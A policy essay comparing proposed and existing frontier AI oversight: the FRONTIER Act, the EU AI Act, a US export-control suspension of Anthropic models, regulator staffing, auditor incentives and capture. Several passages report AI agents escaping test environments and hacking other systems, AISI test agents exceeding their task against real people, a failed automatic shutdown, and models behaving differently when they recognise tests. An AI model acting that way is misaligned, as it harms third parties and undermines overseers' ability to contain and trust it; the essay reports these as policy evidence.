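| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

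Registration tells officials which companies they need to supervise. A large developer would file a yearly statement naming its owners and contacts, and would pay a fee. Unlike a licensing scheme, the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing a complete statement. Critics of regulation may fear that later legislators will add such grounds. The fine for not registering, however, is weak, since a company that has spent $1 billion on AI could easily pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year.

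A published safety framework shows customers, staff and investors what a developer has promised. But a developer has a reason to promise less if the law holds it to its promises. To counter this, the bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for frameworks. It lists topics a framework must address, such as risk thresholds and the security of model weights, but doesn't limit how much risk a threshold may allow. Unless the regulations add a limit, a developer could comply with the law by publishing a detailed but lax framework.

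Companies also have a reason to keep accidents quiet, because news of one helps their rivals. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in danger. Unlike California's SB 53, the bill would count loss of control as an incident even if nobody was hurt. It would therefore cover a loss of control in which an agent only stole data, provided the agent's training had taken enough computing power.

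Reporting places little burden on companies, but its value depends on what officials do with the reports. The Under Secretary's yearly summary for Congress would combine and anonymise the incidents, and the first is not due until 2028, so a rival with the same fault in its systems would learn little from it. Officials may also never hear of an incident if the company hides it and its staff are afraid to report it. The LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticises the sponsors for dropping the whistleblower protections in their June draft, even though the reporting channel is open to any member of the public.

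### Access for testing

A developer that tests its own model has an interest in passing it. The developer may also not know what to look for, because governments keep some knowledge of weapons and hacking secret. Giving officials access to the model before release addresses both problems.

The United States has a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to frontier models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which they and the government choose together.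 The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence.

Even this was a big change for an administration that had mostly left AI companies alone, as Cameron (2026) notes in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. A May draft allowed up to 90 days for the review, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

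The review is voluntary, so a reckless developer can decline it, and it would not cover a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres check the tests, and that the government publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners. Those criteria matter commercially because a bank or power company with early access can repair its software before its competitors do.

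Making the tests compulsory would close only the first gap. OpenAI proposed mandatory testing before release in a blueprint published the same day as the order. Khan (2026) explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that under this plan the government's evaluator could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead once a deadline passed. The deadline protects developers from a slow agency, but if the agency had too few testers, models could be released before it finished testing them.

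### Third-party audits

Developers gain little from being careful if outsiders can't tell which ones are careful. Audits that outsiders trust would let customers and insurers reward the careful firms. Audits cost money and take staff time. They also expose trade secrets, so the FRONTIER Act lets developers stop auditors from copying documents or taking them off the premises.

The bill provides for two kinds of check, a distinction the Foundation for American Innovation also draws. Every large developer would hire an auditor to find out whether it had followed its own framework. The auditor would not judge whether the framework was strict enough. A developer that had promised to test its models once a year, and did so, would pass even if it should have tested them every week.

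For very large developers, a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department would also judge whether the safeguards were good enough and report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier another seven to give an opinion on it. But the bill does not require the developer to follow the verifier's advice or to delay a release in the meantime.

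The standard that verifiers would apply is also odd, because it accepts safeguards if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model's expected benefits are $50 billion and its expected catastrophic harm is $40 billion. It would meet this standard even if the developer had refused to spend $1 billion on a precaution that would remove $30 billion of the harm. The same developer would badly fail the economic test for negligence, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. The Under Secretary could reduce this problem through the rules on what an assessment must cover, but writing the negligence test into the law would be safer. A separate problem is whether verifiers can stay independent of the companies that pay them.

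### Orders to correct

A developer that learns of a fault in its model may delay fixing it if a rival would catch up in the meantime. A regulator can prevent that delay if it has the power to order the repair by a deadline and penalize the developer for missing it.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It starts by asking the developer for documents. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, who may ask for access to the source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel.

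If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce that risk. It can also have the developer restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first hold talks in which the developer offers commitments, and can then make those commitments binding. A developer that refuses access or ignores a measure faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

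This sequence lets officials match the remedy to the problem, but it could take months, and a new model may replace the old one before they finish. Officials may also order a repair that does not work, because the developer knows the model much better than they do. And the Commission controls only the EU market. If it barred a dangerous model, the developer could still offer the model elsewhere, and a pathogen made using it in another country could reach Europe.

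American officials would have no comparable power under the FRONTIER Act. The attorney general could ask a court to make a developer publish its framework or hire a verifier, but not to make it adopt the verifier's recommendations. The next stronger power is an emergency order. If there were no emergency, a developer with mediocre safeguards could therefore ignore its verifier's advice for years, with bad publicity as the main consequence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* similarly criticizes the bill for leaving release decisions to developers.

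### Does EU law cover models in testing?

The Commission may soon use its powers for the first time. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked the two companies how they contain and test their models. In its article on those requests, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, The Next Web noted that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

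Their argument rests on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose. If an agent broke into another company's computers during development, the developer could therefore argue that this was not real-world testing, because nobody intended the agent to leave the laboratory.

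Article 55 gives the Commission a good argument that the EU AI Act covers at least some of what happens before a model's release. The article imposes a duty to reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use, and including development would have little effect if the Act ignored everything before release. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its main pre-training run, so further training of a model already on sale should be covered.

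The Commission's case is weakest for a model that never goes on sale. OpenAI abandoned the training run behind its September escape, and the duties in Article 55 may never apply to the resulting model if it doesn't reach the market. That would be a serious flaw, because a model that escapes during training can do damage whether or not its developer later sells it. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by applying its emergency powers to development and internal use as well as release.

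### Licensing before release

Under a licensing system, a developer may not release a model until officials approve it. This deals with competition more directly than the lighter powers do, because no developer can get ahead by skipping the tests if every developer has to wait for approval.

Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for releasing frontier models and possibly for developing them, citing industries such as aviation and drugs. They also warned that licences could slow innovation and favour established companies. The argument for licensing development is that a model can be stolen or escape its developer's control before release. But officials would have to approve a training run before there is a finished model to test, so they would be judging the developer's security and plans.

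Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that comes close to licensing model releases. It would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, replied to Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that restricting who can build and fully use powerful models would concentrate power in a few companies and governments, which could be more dangerous than wide access. In *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan objected that falling training costs would let more and more groups build such models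 without permission. They also feared that if only a few models were licensed, many products would share the same flaws.

The objection about falling costs has grown stronger as training has become more efficient. But it is a better argument against relying on licences for long than against having them. The first developer to reach a dangerous ability is likely to be a large company that officials can find, and a licence could give others time to prepare before cheaper copies appear. Howard's worry is harder to answer, since a licence for the most capable models would by design leave some people with abilities that others lack. A licence that any developer could obtain by passing published tests would concentrate power less than one that officials granted at their discretion.

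Licensing authorities also tend towards caution because an official who approves a model that later helps to kill people will face an inquiry, while hardly anyone will blame an official who takes six extra months to review a model that would have sped up medical research.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with European and voluntary rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. Such laws are easy to pass partly because they require little change from companies.

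### Emergency stops

The strongest power is to order an emergency stop, though a regulator would rarely use it. It is meant for cases where a developer sees a serious danger but continues because stopping would cost too much. The United States tried something similar in June 2026, without a law designed for the purpose.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump's executive order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from all users.

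Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that Amazon and other companies had warned that people could bypass the models' safeguards for malicious purposes. After two weeks of daily talks, the department let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, ending an 18-day standoff, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

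The government acted within days of a warning, faster than any licensing court or lawsuit could have. But S&P Global (2026) reported that the government acted by secret letter, and that a senior Commerce official later told Congress no other agency had reviewed the decision because the law did not require a review. European officials and other allies complained about depending on decisions made in Washington.

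The legal basis was also doubtful. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, which usually means handing over something like source code. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights. The department also cited a rule on military intelligence in a few named countries, but its order covered foreigners from every country. A company that used the models sued on 23 June.

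In a statement quoted by EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

The FRONTIER Act would create such a process. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", in these steps:

- The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order lasts up to 45 days.
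- The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
- The Secretary can then issue a final order, with written reasons, for 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.
- The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington.

Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its output, so a developer could not evade it by renaming the model.

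These limits are much better than a secret letter, but they have two weaknesses. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. An 18-day suspension like Anthropic's could therefore begin and end without a judge ruling on its merits. The bill also defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of the listed harms. Read literally, these definitions could cover any model that already poses such a risk, even if no disaster is near.

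The power applies only above 10^26 operations, so it might also miss important models, including most of those that Anthropic released in 2026. More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, but the Under Secretary could use regulation only to raise it.

A stop order achieves nothing if the developer cannot carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The Department of Homeland Security could then order emergency action, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed two months after the bill was introduced, which suggests that officials should test these mechanisms before they need them.

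### The American proposals and the states

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill, whose text they had not published by mid-September. According to a Reuters account relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would give developers a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe.

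| | Executive Order 14409 | FRONTIER Act, July version | Senate draft, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models that the NSA finds have advanced hacking abilities | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Models with the most advanced capabilities |
| Who tests | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Developers, with outside auditors or verifiers for the larger ones | Disputed; Klobuchar wants government experts involved |
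| Who can stop a release | Nobody | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | The federal government, though companies could go to court |
| State laws | No change | Displaces those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides state AI laws |

The last row concerns preemption, in which federal law displaces state laws. Developers favour it because one set of rules is cheaper to follow than several. But preemption by a weak federal law can leave the public with less protection than before.

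The sponsors' June draft would have displaced, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought the draft was the best federal plan yet for frontier safety, but that its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

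The FRONTIER Act narrowed the clause to developers' duties concerning catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and enforce general laws, which should leave room for ordinary negligence claims. But the Act dropped the three-year limit. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's law as the main targets.

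The bill would also leave a gap between the end of state duties and the start of federal ones. It sets no delay for preemption, but gives large developers a year to publish federal frameworks. Verification would take longer to begin. If Commerce took the full 180 days it has to write the rules and licensed the first verifier on the day it finished them, the largest developers could wait another year before hiring one, for a total of about 18 months. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects it to take years. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

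Americans for Responsible Innovation also argues that obeying federal rules should not protect a developer from lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act does not give developers this protection, but it shields licensed verifiers from almost all claims if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe.

### Should officials be able to stop a model?

People who want regulators to be able to stop developers argue that reporting duties don't change a developer's main incentive. Suppose a company with $30 billion in annual revenue could earn about $250 million more, a tenth of its monthly revenue, by releasing a model a month early, before it has finished testing. Under a reporting law, the release is legal as long as the company publishes what it has done. Even if it withheld the report for that month, a fine of $1 million a day would cost it only $30 million. Defying an emergency order for the month, at $10 million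 a day, would cost it $300 million, more than it would gain from the early release, and its executives could go to prison.

The LessWrong post *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* similarly calculates that a full year of daily fines under the June draft would come to barely 1% of such a company's revenue. It suggests a daily fine of at least 0.1% of annual revenue instead. For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, that is $30 million a day, so ignoring even a reporting duty would be expensive.

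Reports change incentives somewhat. They give victims evidence of carelessness, help insurers set premiums and help legislators decide whether to go further. But their effect depends on people who may react slowly or not at all, and a company in close competition may care more about the next month than about later consequences.

Stopping a model also delays its benefits. If a month's delay costs the public $2 billion in lost benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 500. Delaying 20 models a year by a month each would cost $40 billion, while delaying only the two most worrying ones would cost $4 billion. A power to stop particular models is therefore much cheaper than licensing all of them, provided that officials can tell which ones are dangerous. They can do that only if they have tested the models,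 so the regulator would also need access for testing.

Political misuse is a more serious objection. A government could suspend the model of a company that had criticised it, or companies could use safety complaints to hold up a competitor. Amazon, whose warning helped bring about the June order, develops its own models. Its warning may still have been right, but officials need their own evidence before acting on such a warning. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security and could overrule that official's advice, so the decision would rest with one member of the president's cabinet. Quick court review of provisional orders would reduce the danger of misuse while still letting officials act fast.

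The government could misuse its power over frontier models even if Congress passes nothing. Commerce took two leading models offline under existing law, though the legal grounds were shaky. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published six days later by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, described the order as a significant new use of export controls that raised questions for the whole industry. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would help prevent a repeat, though an administration could still try to avoid the limit by citing another reason, such as foreign espionage.

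Opponents also fear that American developers would lose their lead to countries without such rules. How much they would lose depends on whether the government delays releases or training runs. If officials take 30 days to test each model before release, customers get every model a month late, but the delay does not grow, because the developer can train the next model while officials test the last one. If a developer has to wait a month for permission before each training run, and does three runs in a row each year, it loses three months of its lead every year. A foreign rival six months behind would catch up in two years without working any faster.

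## Do regulators have the capacity to oversee AI companies?

A regulator can use such powers only if it has skilled staff, money, access to the models, legal authority, and enough independence to publish findings that companies or ministers dislike. No government has all five. The EU has strong powers but struggles to hire. Britain has more testers but no law that lets them require a test. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, spends far less than Britain.

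### The agencies

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. In June 2026 it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Virkkunen (2025), the commissioner for technology, told the European Parliament in *Answer for question E-001868/25* that the Commission had been aiming for 202 full-time posts by the end of 2025.

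The office got its powers over frontier models in August. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that would use them had 36 people, slightly below the Commission's figure. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. Eight think tanks want the team of 36 to grow to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item.

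Citizenship and relocation requirements, as well as money, make it hard for the EU AI Office to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes a search for specialists who hold European citizenship and will move to Brussels, which rules out most British and American researchers. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the post of head of AI safety was vacant from June 2024 until December 2025. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 more enforcement jobs for 2027, if the budget allows, on one-year contracts renewable up to six years in total.

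Transformer reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The comparison with the EU's AI Office in Brussels is slightly too favourable to AISI, because the AI Office also promotes AI and coordinates 27 governments, while AISI can concentrate on research and testing. But AISI cannot fine a developer or block a release. Anthropic chose to give AISI access to its Mythos and Fable models before release, and a minister said in a House of Lords debate that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with that access (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

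The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April, the administration hired and fired a director within days. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that the head of the center's parent institute took over as acting director.

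California and New York have assigned oversight of AI companies to existing agencies. SB 53 sends incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with wildfires and earthquakes, and leaves lawsuits to the attorney general. New York's new office will be part of a department that supervises banks and insurers, so it will have colleagues with experience examining reluctant companies.

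| | Staff | Money | Access to models | Place in government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Over 140, with over 40 on AI safety | €46.5 million at the start | Can demand it | Part of the Commission |
| CAISSI (US) | No permanent director | $10 million a year | Companies' choice | Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House |
| AISI (UK) | About 250, with about 90 technical | Around $80 million a year | Companies' choice | Part of a ministry |
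| California and New York | Existing agencies, plus a new office in New York | State budgets | Documents and incident reports | Emergency services, attorneys general and a financial regulator |

AI companies operate on a much larger scale than regulators. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing power for research and training. CAISSI's annual budget would cover less than 18 hours of that spending. In 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, roughly four times the number of people who work in the EU's AI safety unit.

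A regulator doesn't have to match its industry's spending, because checking a model costs much less than building one. Aviation authorities, for example, are smaller than aircraft makers. But 40 people who must read every developer's safety reports, run tests, follow up complaints and prepare court cases will have to choose which developers to watch. If the Commission opens the investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that Bloomberg reported, the same small group will face two of the world's richest companies.

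The national authorities that will enforce the EU's rules on high-risk systems are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would serve as their contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai.

### The information gap

Hiring more staff would only partly improve regulators' oversight, because developers learn what their models can do months before any official does. Developers also employ most of the people who could interpret a model's test results, and in most countries they decide how outsiders may test it.

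高 reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. California's legislators likewise set their compute threshold without knowing how many of Anthropic's models would fall below it.

A legal right of access only partly closes the gap between what regulators know and what companies know. Officials who can demand documents still have to know which ones exist. If they have two weeks to test a model, they will understand it less well than engineers who have used it every day for months and know which instructions bring out its worst behaviour. Governments' secret knowledge of weapons and hacking makes up for some of this disadvantage.

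Testing dangerous models is itself dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents in one of the institute's own cyber tests went well beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools an attacker would have. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and redesigned the tests, then resumed most of the work around the start of October. AISI is one of the best-equipped public testers in the world, so a new agency with a tenth of the staff should expect similar problems.

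### When a model recognises a test

A regulator's test is useful only if the model behaves the same way outside it. Bengio and colleagues warn that as models get better at recognising tests, a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

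The effect does not always make models look safer than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for greatly improved its results if the stated purpose was right and greatly worsened them if it was wrong.

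This is mildly reassuring about those models, but it raises doubts about the tests, because a model that misidentifies a test's purpose may fail for reasons unrelated to how it behaves in real use. The comparison also required records of real use, which the developer holds. A regulator that can only run tests would have missed the gap between test results and real use. Access to a sample of those records, with customers' details removed, might therefore be more useful to a regulator than another month of testing the model.

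### Fees, pay and computing power

The simplest way to give a regulator more money is to charge the companies it supervises. A fee of 0.1% of revenue on six developers that each make $30 billion a year would raise $180 million annually, 18 times CAISI's budget. New York's financial regulator already covers its costs by charging the firms it supervises.

An agency may go easy on the companies that pay for it. The FDA has charged drug companies fees since 1992 and in return promised to finish reviews by set deadlines. Reviews became faster, but *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that regulators later withdrew drugs for safety reasons more often if the FDA had approved them just before a deadline, though FDA staff disputed some of the data. The study suggests that the danger comes more from the deadlines than from the fees themselves. A levy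 that is fixed by law, and that companies cannot renegotiate every few years in exchange for faster service, should carry less of this risk.

With more money, agencies could pay higher salaries, as some US financial regulators already do by setting their own pay scales outside the normal civil service. But no agency can match the highest offers from AI companies. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, ten times CAISI's annual funding. AISI has still recruited senior people from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, perhaps because it offers work on several companies' models and some influence over policy. Dropping the citizenship rule for technical posts might help the EU's recruitment more than a modest pay rise would.

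Public computing power would make officials less dependent on developers, who can see a regulator's test questions when the tests run on their servers. Testing on government machines would keep the questions private. Renting 1,000 chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $17.5 million, which a government can afford but is more than CAISI's entire budget. A harder problem than cost is that the developer would have to hand over the model's weights, which would be easy to steal from a poorly defended government computer.

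### Who should pay the auditor?

Governments can also use private auditors, as the FRONTIER Act proposes. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. A critical report could cost it $25 million. Both sides know that the developer can choose another auditor next year, so the developer need not make any threat.

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers changed several things together:

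- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent engineers went back to measure a random sample of the emissions again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. The same auditors reported more truthfully under the new system than under the old, so the result did not depend on finding more honest people.

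Because the researchers changed several things at once, nobody can say how much random assignment alone would have achieved. The repeat measurements may have mattered as much, and they are the hardest part to copy for AI. An engineer can remeasure smoke from a chimney in an afternoon, but two competent teams can test the same AI model and disagree about how dangerous it is. A government that wanted to check private auditors' work would still need to hire its own testers.

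Random assignment also works best with many auditors, and only a few organisations can examine a frontier model today. A government could still choose the auditor, pay it from a levy on developers and forbid it to sell them other services. The US Senate voted for a similar plan for credit ratings in 2010, after agencies had given top grades to mortgage securities whose sellers paid for the ratings. The final law replaced the plan with a study. Developers could fairly object that an assigned auditor might know their systems badly in the first year, but this objection would be weak by the third.

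The Federation of American Scientists wants research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to check the government's cyber tests. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Because they depend on the government instead, they are better placed to resist pressure from a company than from a minister.

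### Competing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that private regulators oversee AI developers. A government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, license regulators that can show their methods achieve those results, and require each developer to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to meet the target, while officials would check their performance and withdraw the licences of those that fall short.

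Private regulators could pay market salaries and change their rules in weeks, but developers might pick the most lenient one. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government's targets to prevent this. That should work for harms that happen often, since officials would soon notice if one regulator's clients leaked customers' data five times as often as another's.

Regulatory markets, in which governments license private regulators and AI companies choose among them, look more promising for everyday harms than for the catastrophic risks that justify the strictest tier. Officials would be much less likely to notice a lax regulator when the harm is a rare catastrophe. Suppose the target is a yearly chance of disaster of 1 in 1,000, and a lax regulator lets it rise to 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a disaster would still be about 90%, compared with 99% under a strict regulator. The lax regulator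 would probably keep its licence and, being cheaper, win most of the customers. Officials could instead judge private regulators by near misses and surprise tests, but they would then need much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to supply.

### What the public can do

People outside government can make up for some of an agency's weakness if they know what is going on. CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, according to ABC News. Members of Congress started asking why in August, but CAISSI had not resumed by November. Questions from legislators have worked better in Brussels, where the Commission gave its official count of AI safety staff because a Polish MEP asked.

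According to Hansard, the MP Anneliese Dodds said in a House of Commons debate in May 2026 that AISI's testing before release had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. AISI had no power to stop them, so her complaint was in effect an argument for giving some regulator that power.

Publishing inspection results does not automatically improve conduct. An influential study by Jin and Leslie attributed a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning to hygiene grades posted in Los Angeles restaurant windows, but a later reanalysis by Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader found no such effect. Diners can avoid a restaurant with a bad grade, but the people threatened by a dangerous AI model may not be its customers, so they may be unable to protect themselves by refusing to use it.

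Whistleblowers can tell officials things that no published report contains. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 large American corporate frauds and found that employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the securities regulator 7%. In health care, where employees who report fraud against the government can receive part of the money recovered, they exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. This suggests that rewards prompt more reporting than protection alone, although fraud is easier to document than a weak safety test. SB 53 protects staff who report serious dangers but does not offer them a financial reward.

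The EU now has a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI companies. Its usefulness depends on whether the staff of a small office have time to read the reports. If OpenAI executives did dismiss early internal warnings, as The New York Times reported, a regulator with such a tool might have heard of the problem before Hugging Face did.

Some questions should be put to citizens more than to experts, above all how much risk is acceptable in exchange for faster progress. A citizens' assembly is a representative group, chosen by lot, that questions specialists and then makes recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising the abortion law, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum by 66% to 34%. In France, 150 citizens drew up 149 proposals on climate policy, but gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. An assembly's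 influence depends largely on what politicians have promised to do with its recommendations.

The AI Act relies on an advisory forum that includes companies and civil society groups. Applications closed in September 2025. In April 2026, campaigners were still protesting about the delay and secrecy in setting it up, according to Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. Companies can contact officials directly in the meantime, so the delay probably hurt the campaigners more than the companies.

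### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the industry it supervises at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established firms often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. For example, an audit that costs $5 million a year would take 10% of the revenue of a developer with $50 million in annual revenue, but less than 0.02% for one with $30 billion.

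Revenue and spending thresholds are the usual protection for newcomers, and SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both have them. It also helps if officials publish the tests a model must pass, so that a newcomer can prepare without knowing anyone in the agency. Suspicion of big companies that ask for regulation is healthy, but it should depend on what they ask for. Anthropic's proposal to lower the compute threshold would bring more of its own models under the law, while a demand for federal rules that override stricter state ones would save its supporters money.

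In the other form of capture, officials adopt the industry's views through shared training, hopes of a later job or dependence on its goodwill. An agency that tests models only by invitation has a particular reason to avoid offending developers, since they can stop inviting it. The EU's right to demand access is the best protection against this pressure, but its six-year limit on contracts increases the risk of capture. Every technical specialist it hires will need another job within six years, and AI developers are the most likely employers.

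A long ban on joining the industry would reduce this temptation, but would also deter many of the people the agency needs. Evidence from finance suggests the temptation can be weaker than it looks. A 2015 study by deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal followed 336 lawyers at the US securities regulator and found that those who later joined law firms defending its targets had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps to show their skill. But it also found signs of leniency among those who left for firms that specialise in lobbying the regulator. A ban of a year or two on dealing with one's former agency, and a rule against agency staff working on a past employer's models, seem a reasonable compromise.

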